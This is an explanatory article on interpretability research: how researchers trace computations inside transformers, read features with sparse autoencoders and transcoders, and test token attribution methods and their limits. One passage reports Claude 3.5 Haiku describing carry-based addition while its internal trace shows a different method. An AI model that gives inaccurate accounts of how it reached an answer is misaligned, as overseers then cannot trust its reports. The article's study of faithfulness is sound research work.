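# How far interpretability tools can trace what happens inside large language models

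## What does it mean to trace a connection inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. A training procedure adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. Engineers do not write the rules for making these predictions, and after training nobody has a description of what the numbers do. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to supply one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the field's most detailed branch, mechanistic interpretability, to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

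Tracing is the part of interpretability research that starts from a particular output. For example, when a model produces the word "Austin", a researcher may want to know which words in the prompt led to it and by what route through the model. The answer depends on the layout of the transformer, the design almost all current language models share.

### One prompt through a transformer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin".

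A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. This prompt has ten tokens if each word and the colon count as one. Many tokenisers keep "Ralph" whole when a space precedes it but split it into "R" and "alph" when there is no space.

An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back in. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms information within a single position. For the vector $x$ at one position, a layer computes

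$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where the sum runs over the attention heads, units that work in parallel. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next.

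By the final layer, the vector at "is" must hold the information needed to predict "Austin". A transformer with no layers could only embed "is" and unembed it, so at best it would reproduce how often each word follows "is" in ordinary text. Full-sized models still have this direct path, and it helps them predict pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". It doesn't help here, because the prediction depends on information from "capital", "state" and "Dallas", which only attention can move to the last position.

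Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream's content at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier parts. An early part is connected to a later one if it writes along directions in the stream that the later one reads. Setting aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the strength of this connection can be measured by multiplying the early part's output weights by the later part's input weights, even when many layers separate them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Tracing a connection on a given prompt means finding such a pair and working out how much passed between them.

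Attention makes this harder, since each head does two jobs with separate sets of weights. One job is choosing where to look. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one, and the match between query and key sets how much weight each position receives. These weights form the attention pattern $A$, and researchers call this half of the head the query-key or QK circuit. The other job is carrying information across. The head computes a value vector at each position, averages the values according to the pattern, and writes the result into the stream at the current position; this half is the output-value or OV circuit. In symbols,

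$$A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only on the left, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ appear only on the right. For a given attention weight, what a position receives from an earlier token depends only on that token.

The split can cause visible errors. In one-layer models without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" and passes the same information to each. Researchers can predict this error from the weights, though it would be hard to explain from the model's outputs alone.

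"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a useful simplification in which researchers run the model once, save the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, so researchers can add up each token's share. However, the calculation no longer explains why a head attended where it did. Several tracing tools share this limitation.

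### Why single neurons are hard to read

An MLP consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function, such as a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Tracing would be much easier if each neuron stood for one concept. Most seem not to, although in 2026 researchers began to dispute again how readable neurons are. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Responding to unrelated kinds of input in this way is called polysemanticity.

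The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours in a space of two neurons, with red at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first neuron reacts to all three colours, so its value alone doesn't always identify the colour. Projecting onto the three directions can still recover it. If only red is present, the projections are 1 for red and −½ for green and blue, and a ReLU removes the negative values. If red and green are both present, each reads at half strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel to zero, which is the same result as when no colour is present.

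Superposition therefore works only when few properties are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce it unaided. The researchers trained a tiny network to represent five properties of varying importance in two dimensions. When the properties were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon, with some interference between neighbours. Real models have far more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare properties are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

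The evidence for all of this is strongest in toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what carries over to real ones. Superposition is also not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is active in only one situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, about 0.8. If the neuron is active in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, although nothing is in superposition. A survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), also reports a mathematical result in which random starting weights alone produce polysemantic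 neurons, even when the network has more neurons than it needs.

Whatever the cause, researchers now mostly look for directions and leave the individual neurons aside. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train on a model's internal activity. It rewrites an activity vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant and most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero on any given token. Training penalises two things, the squared error of the reconstruction and the total of the strengths, and the second penalty keeps the active set small. Each unit $i$, with its direction $d_i$, is a feature, and researchers label it by reading passages of text on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to an MLP with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They take no position on whether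 the model is in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the model, but not how the MLP turned its input into its output. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, again with few features active, so that it can stand in for the MLP. Cross-layer transcoders, a later variant, also write to the outputs of all subsequent MLPs. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's interpretable. On so small a sample that is a tie, which was enough for their purpose because they only needed transcoder features to be no harder to interpret.

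### Tokens, parts and mechanisms

Someone who asks why the model wrote "Austin" may want to know which input tokens mattered, which internal parts mattered, such as particular heads or features, or how those parts worked together, in what order and through which connections. A score for each token answers the first question, but people often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Suppose one model has memorised the sentence and goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", while another works out Texas on the way. Both depend on the token "Dallas", and their token scores could be identical. Knowing that a "Texas" feature mattered also explains little until one knows what activated it and what it activated in turn. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found both routes side by side, one going from Dallas through Texas to Austin and the other skipping Texas.

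The kind of evidence matters as much as the question. If a probe (a simple classifier) can recover "Texas" from the residual stream, that correlation shows the information is present, but the rest of the model may not use it. Attribution goes further and calculates, from the weights and the activity on one run, how much one thing contributed to another. The result depends on what the calculation holds fixed, such as the attention patterns. An intervention changes an internal value and measures the effect downstream.

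Lindsey and colleagues used attribution to propose the Texas route and interventions to test it. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell, the features that promote naming a capital changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a mere correlation would not have predicted. Researchers now commonly combine the two methods in this way. In an overview by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution as a source of hypotheses about circuits (sets of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour) and intervention as a way to check them.

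### One output or many

Swapping Texas for California gives evidence about only one prompt and others close to it. An explanation of one output on one prompt is called local, and one that holds across many prompts is called global. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a feature that is active on Polish surnames. An intervention on one input may show that this feature activates some later feature, but it can't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature on other inputs, or whether the later feature is sometimes inactive when the Polish one is active. Averaging over many inputs helps test the general claim but hides how much the connection mattered on any one of them.

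Their transcoders separate the two parts of the answer. For two features at the same token position, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is

$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big),$$

where $z_i(x)$ is how active the earlier feature is on this input, $d_i$ is the direction it writes and $e_j$ the direction to which the later feature responds. The first factor changes with every prompt. The second comes from the trained weights and stays the same for all prompts. Weights alone can be informative: for one feature in the small model GPT-2, the authors computed which vocabulary tokens would activate it most directly, and the top of the list held "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". They had not needed to look at a single sentence. But the fixed factor gives no idea how often the earlier feature is active, and a connection that runs through an attention head also depends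 on the attention pattern, which is local again.

An attribution graph maps how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. In the joint overview, Lindsey and colleagues compare these graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Addition also provides an example of a model describing its own work incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right answer to 36 + 59, and when researchers asked how it got there, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In the trace by Lindsey and colleagues, one path estimated the sum at about 92 while another looked up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two combined to give 95. These steps belong to a different method, although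 the trace is incomplete and can't rule out a carrying step that it missed. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learning to do arithmetic by a separate process.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For instance, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

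People cannot test an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe what the model did.

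An explanation has to be tested on the model itself, usually through an intervention. If the explanation claims that some part mattered, changing that part should change the output in the way the explanation predicts. The test must also be one that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an earlier finding that some explanation methods produce the same output even after someone replaces the model's weights with random ones, which means that those methods do not describe the model.

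Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so it won't match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. How to measure that degree is still an open problem. Nobody can check an explanation by observing the model's reasoning directly, so each test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary between tasks and models.

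## What does a token attribution score tell you?

Token attribution gives each token in a prompt a score for how much it contributed to one chosen output. For the prompt about Dallas, a method might give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital" and a score near zero to "Fact". These scores are appealing largely because people can read them without knowing about attention heads or MLPs. They are harder to interpret, because each method measures something different and the list of scores doesn't show what was measured.

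The methods start from the same function $f$, which gives the logit of the chosen next token from the embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the prompt's $n$ tokens. Each method works out how changing these embeddings affects $f$, either analytically or by rerunning the model, and turns the effect into one score per prompt token. An answer of several hundred tokens has several hundred such functions, and combining their scores is a separate problem.

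### The main methods

The cheapest methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes when an embedding moves very slightly. Input times gradient multiplies that rate by the embedding itself:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

If $f$ were a weighted sum of its inputs, these products would add up to the logit exactly. But language models are far from linear, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gradient can be zero where a larger change to the input would alter the output considerably.

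Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by collecting gradients along a whole path. The path is a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which stands for an uninformative input, to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

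For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests an all-zero embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients. Most points on the line from that baseline to the input are then embeddings that match no token in the vocabulary.

Occlusion replaces one token with a placeholder for its absence, reruns the model and records the difference in output, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. This difference measures the effect of losing that token while all the others stay in place. The method requires no gradients and takes one extra run per token.

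Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty prompt one by one in random order and noting how much the output changes as each one arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

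where $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets and a hundred have more than $10^{30}$, so practical tools such as SHAP estimate the sum from a sample.

Attention-based scores reuse the attention patterns the model has already computed. Some use the last layer's weights, while attention rollout combines the patterns of all layers to trace paths from a token to the output. The patterns don't show what information each head copied, so a token can get a high score even if the head copied almost nothing from it. Pramanik and colleagues add that attention weights can often change without much effect on the prediction, and that they don't capture influence that passes through the MLPs.

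Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed it, keeping the total unchanged. For ReLU networks without bias terms, one common version gives the same scores as input times gradient, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also violates implementation invariance, which many researchers require of attribution methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines this as the requirement that scores depend only on the mapping from inputs to outputs, not on how a network computes it. Gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the requirement. But it is a limitation for someone who wants to trace a mechanism, because a model that has memorised "Austin" and one that derives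 it from the intermediate step "Texas" must get identical scores if their outputs agree on every input.

### Two functions with the same scores

Even when two functions have different outputs, their scores can coincide. Take a model with two inputs, each either present (1) or absent (0), and two possible rules:

$$f_{\text{OR}} = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad f_{\text{AND}} = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

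OR is like a film review that contains both "dreadful" and "awful", where either word is enough for a "negative" verdict. AND is like the Dallas prompt, where the model needs both "capital" and "Dallas". Both functions output 1 when both inputs are present and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

At $(1, 1)$, the OR function is at its maximum, so a small change in either input doesn't change the output and both gradients are 0. Removing one input doesn't change the output either, because the other is enough to keep it at 1. At the same point, the AND function's gradients are both 1, and removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0.

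Integrated gradients follows the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where both inputs equal $\alpha$. The OR function rises along the first half of this line and is flat along the second, so the gradient for each input is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.5. The AND function is flat first and then rises, so the average is again 0.5.

Shapley values give the same result by averaging each input's effect on the output over every order in which the inputs can be added. Under OR, the first input added raises the output by 1 and the second doesn't change it. Under AND, only the second raises it by 1. Each input comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5 under both rules.

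| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input times gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The change from baseline to input is 1 in both cases. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide that 1 between the inputs, a property called completeness, but here they give the same scores whether either input is enough or both are needed. Gradient and occlusion scores distinguish the two cases, but they total 0 for OR and 2 for AND. A user who saw only the zeros for OR might conclude that neither word mattered.

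### What counts as absent

The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, the first input stays fixed and only the second changes. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then give 0 and 0 for OR but 0 and 1 for AND, so the scores now distinguish the two rules. Both baselines are valid, since one compares the prompt with an empty prompt and the other compares it with a prompt missing only the second word.

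Computing Shapley values also requires deciding what replaces an absent token. Sarpong and Commey describe three common choices: a fixed reference value, an average over values drawn from other examples, or an average over only the values that are likely given the remaining tokens. The two averages agree only if the inputs are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. After "Barack", for instance, an average over likely values would consist almost entirely of "Obama", while an average over other examples could include any word.

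With so many choices, methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report them.

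*Explainable AI needs formalization* makes a different complaint, that gradients, Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all give credit to inputs unrelated to the quantity the model predicts. For example, a model might estimate a patient's temperature by subtracting the thermometer's known error from its reading. The error has nothing to do with the patient, yet it receives a weight of −1. That weight would mislead a doctor looking for signs of illness, but it correctly describes what the model computes.

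### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The OR and AND functions are toy examples, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. "Feature" in the title means any input variable, such as a pixel or a loan applicant's income. The paper covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score is the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

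The user in their setting wants to know how the model behaves near the present input. For example, would raising an applicant's income raise or lower the predicted chance of default? The user sees the attribution scores and may apply any rule to them. The rule's sensitivity and specificity are its rates of correct answers for the two possible behaviours, each taken in the worst case over all models that behave that way. The main theorem is that for every complete and linear method,

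$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin also reaches 1, so the scores give the user no guaranteed advantage over guessing.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as all-zeros and training-data baselines nearly always do. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large neural networks with ReLUs can do this.

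The one-input case shows why the result holds. By completeness, the score is $f(x) - f(x')$. Let the baseline $x'$ be 0 and the present input $x$ be 1. The function $f(x) = x$ gets a score of 1 and is rising at the present input. Another function rises from 0 to 2 by the halfway point, then falls steadily to a value of 1 at the present input, where it is still falling. It also gets a score of 1. We can therefore give any local behaviour any score by changing the function far from the present input. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because it lets us ignore the other inputs when a function depends on only one.

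The theorem limits what a user may infer from SHAP and integrated gradients, which satisfy both requirements. Sarpong and Commey summarise the paper as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

A worst-case theorem leaves open the possibility that attribution scores work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against relying on this. They prove that, in a very simple family of one-input functions with a randomly drawn parameter, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. On 20 examples per dataset, they tested whether the scores could show if increasing an input would raise the output, and if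 the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two related local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was near guessing on images. The experiments included no language models.

Despite these theorems, the plain gradient is always right about sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, because that is what a gradient measures. In linear models, most methods recover the behaviour exactly. A user can also do without attribution scores and run the model many times on altered inputs to see how its output changes. For ten inputs and a model whose output never changes faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially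 with the number of inputs that vary together, so this approach suits a precise question about a few tokens better than an open-ended search through a long prompt.

People also tend to ask different questions about prompts from those in the theorem. They usually want to know what would happen if "Dallas" were missing or replaced with "Oakland", rather than if its embedding moved by 5%. Occlusion with the relevant replacement measures this directly. Integrated gradients still can't reliably answer these questions, as in the theorem. A score of 0.5 is compatible with removing the word having a large effect, as under AND, or no effect, as under OR.

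### Testing scores by removing tokens

Researchers usually choose between two lists of scores for the same output by experiment. In a deletion test, they remove tokens from the prompt in order of score, highest first, and the answer changes sooner with the better list. In an insertion test, they start from a blank prompt and restore tokens in the same order, and the answer returns sooner with the better list. Two related tests use a fixed selection of top-scoring tokens. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when those tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how closely the output matches the original when only those tokens remain.

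Redundancy complicates these tests. In the OR example, removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so a deletion test shows no change until both are removed, even if the list ranked them correctly.

A more serious problem is that deletion produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. Without "Dallas", the prompt reads "Fact: the capital of the state containing is". If the model then predicts something other than "Austin", the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence. Replacing the word's embedding with zeros doesn't help, because a zero embedding is just as unlike the training data. Occlusion and SHAP have the same weakness when they use such replacements, so a deletion test may share the error of the method it is supposed to check.

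A gentler test masks tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. For a token with score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency version of the test keeps the token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness version reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens are more likely to be zeroed. Researchers then measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, relative to the shift when every embedding is zero.

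### What the 2026 evaluations found

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this gentler test. (Decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots, have the left-to-right layout described earlier.) A method that gives generally high scores keeps more words, and keeping more of the prompt preserves more of the output. On IMDb film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores then beat integrated gradients on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089, although they contain no information about the model.

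Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each list so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a common target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi ,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. They repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarised each method by the area under the resulting curve. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a further run on Llama-3.1-70B. The data consisted of two sets of film reviews, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and two tasks in which the model wrote freely, one about short stories and one about biographies.

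Random scores now had the lowest average sufficiency on all three models, so the attribution methods did carry information, but no method was clearly the best. On each of the two smaller models, all the methods except ReAGent, which uses a second language model to propose replacement words, had averages within 0.02 of one another.

The attribution methods did worse on comprehensiveness, where random scores matched or beat some of them. On one of the smaller models, random scores averaged 0.779, ahead of raw attention (0.768) and value zeroing (0.766), an occlusion method that zeroes a token's internal representation. On the other small model, random scores tied with integrated gradients at 0.499 and beat input times gradient at 0.493. On the 70-billion-parameter model, random scores beat integrated gradients, 0.377 to 0.366.

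Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention and had the best average comprehensiveness score on every model. Its lead was sometimes tiny (0.520 against 0.517 on one model), and the number of layers it used was set to whatever performed best for each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

The existing methods did better on ordinary deletion and insertion tests. Huang and Chan removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the model's classification flipped. On Llama-3.1-8B, every method beat random scores on average in both tests. The same was true on Mistral, except that ReAGent did not beat random scores in deletion. Random scores therefore look competitive on one measure and poor on another, with the same models and much of the same data, so anyone ranking attribution methods has to specify the test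 used.

Huang and Chan also found that on their corrected tests the methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They can't tell whether the top of each list is in the wrong order or whether the model simply needs more context before any word is useful. Their tests reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs but don't remove it, because they still set embeddings to zero.

Pramanik and colleagues instead tested whether scores fall on the right part of the prompt. They built 2,000 paragraphs by joining part of a story to a passage that contained the answer to a science question, for instance that photosynthesis happens mainly in the leaves. A good method should put its weight on the science passage, not the story. They tried ten methods on GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5. Integrated gradients and attention rollout put more weight on the story than on the science passage in all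 four models. Their own method, HETA, came first on all four, and ReAGent came second.

HETA multiplies an attention-based weight by a sum of two quantities: the curvature of the output with respect to a token's embedding, and the change in the model's predictions when that token is masked. The curvature can be large where the gradient is zero. HETA would therefore help with some cases that gradients miss, but not with the OR function. At $(1,1)$ that function has no curvature, and masking either input alone changes nothing, so both quantities are zero.

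These results need caution. The paper's measure, as defined, can't exceed 1 for scores that are never negative, yet the paper reports between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA, so the published values must be on some other scale. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the relevant words. Agreement with such labels makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful. A model may know from its training that photosynthesis happens in leaves and answer without using the passage, and a faithful method would then get a lower score for showing this. The paper also measures faithfulness with the earlier version of the random-masking tests, in which Huang and Chan found the bias towards high scores. ReAGent did well here but poorly in Huang and Chan's tests, and the difference may partly reflect settings, since Huang and Chan ran it in a reduced form to save time.

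### Giving the model a familiar kind of absence

If broken sentences are the problem, one solution is to replace a token only with tokens that could plausibly stand in its place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this with the model's own probabilities. For a prompt $p$, a response $r$ and the prompt token at position $\mu$, their score is

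$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with position } \mu \text{ unknown})} .$$

The denominator is the average probability of the response when every token in the vocabulary is tried as a substitute, weighted by how likely the model finds each one given the rest of the prompt. A high score means that the actual token made the response much more likely than this average. The paper applies the method to eight models but only seven prompts.

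The sum for a single score has one term for each token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands. If the surrounding text makes a token almost certain, its score is close to zero even if the model relies on it heavily, because averaging over the alternatives hardly changes the prompt.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the problem starts earlier, in training. Ordinary training rewards good predictions but doesn't teach a model to respond sensibly when a token is missing, so any attribution method applied afterwards has to assume a behavior the model wasn't trained for. They propose training the model so that its attributions are faithful, and they set two conditions for faithfulness.

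The condition they call agreement is that the scores predict what happens under an intervention. If $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of output token $y$ and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the scores imply, then for every intervention in a stated family

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance. Validity is the condition that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs which those interventions create. On this account gradients fail on agreement, because they describe tiny changes and users care about large ones. Occlusion with zeros or random tokens fails on validity.

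To meet both conditions, the Guide Labs researchers built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all of them, with a special mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. The mask therefore comes to mean that nothing is known about a position, and a prompt with "Dallas" masked is the kind of input the model was trained on. In the ideal case, such a model learns to average over the plausible substitutes by itself, the calculation that Shilpika and colleagues carry out token by token.

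Steerling-8B also routes its predictions through labelled concepts from a library of more than 33,000, so each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. Changing the concepts therefore changes the logit by exactly the amount calculated from their contributions.

The main objection to designs of this kind is that they make models weaker. Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing power, and reports a small loss in performance that stayed constant as the models grew. It trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens in the main run and another 150 billion afterwards. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developer's own figures, and they measure how much the design weakens the model,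 not how accurate its token scores are. The approach also doesn't help with models already trained in the ordinary way, although Madsen and colleagues say that fine-tuning can add the same properties with weaker guarantees.

Both conditions apply only to a stated family of interventions, and the choice of family matters a great deal for token scores. Steerling-8B scores a token by masking it and measuring the change in the logit, so the score automatically matches the effect of masking that token alone. The sum of two scores may not match the effect of masking both tokens. If the model followed the OR rule, both scores would be 0, and adding them would give a predicted drop of 0. Under the AND rule, both would be 1, and the predicted drop would be 2. The true drop is 1 in each case, and finding it requires running the model again with both tokens masked.

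## Can attribution follow a long answer back to the prompt?

The scores described so far explain one output token at a time. Pramanik and colleagues, for instance, scored only the first token of each answer in their test with science passages. But reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token becomes input for the next. A word in the prompt can therefore shape the answer through text the model wrote in between.

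*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) gives an example from MorehopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions. The prompt contains facts about a film, and the question asks how many letters lie between the first and last letters of the director's first name. The director is Martha Coolidge, so the answer is 4. A model that reasons in writing will usually write "Martha" first and then count. When it gets to "4", it can read the name from its own text, so an attribution method applied directly to "4" may give almost no credit to the prompt sentence that names the director.

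### Multiplying scores along a path

Suppose that an answer depends 0.9 on a generated token $g$ and 0.1 on a prompt token $p_1$, while $g$ depends 0.8 on another prompt token $p_2$ and 0.2 on $p_1$. Scoring the answer directly gives $p_1$ a score of 0.1 and $p_2$ a score of 0. To include the indirect influence, we multiply the scores along each path from a prompt token to the answer, then add up the paths:

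$$p_1:\; 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28, \qquad p_2:\; 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72 .$$

The token that seemed irrelevant now has most of the credit.

This arithmetic requires scores that are never negative, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one and paths with opposite signs could cancel. The scores behind each generated token must also add up to 1, so that the prompt's shares do too. As a result, the prompt's total is the same for a full stop that the model would have written after almost any text as for a name it could only have found in the prompt. Adding the paths also assumes that sources contribute separately, which is false for the OR and AND functions in the previous section.

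Multiplication also assumes that the answer uses whatever the prompt token contributed to $g$. Suppose the model writes "MARTHA" because the prompt asks for names in capitals. The instruction strongly affects this token, and the token strongly affects the count, but the count would still be 4 if the name were in lower case. The product therefore attributes to the instruction an effect on the answer that it didn't have.

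### A graph over the generated text

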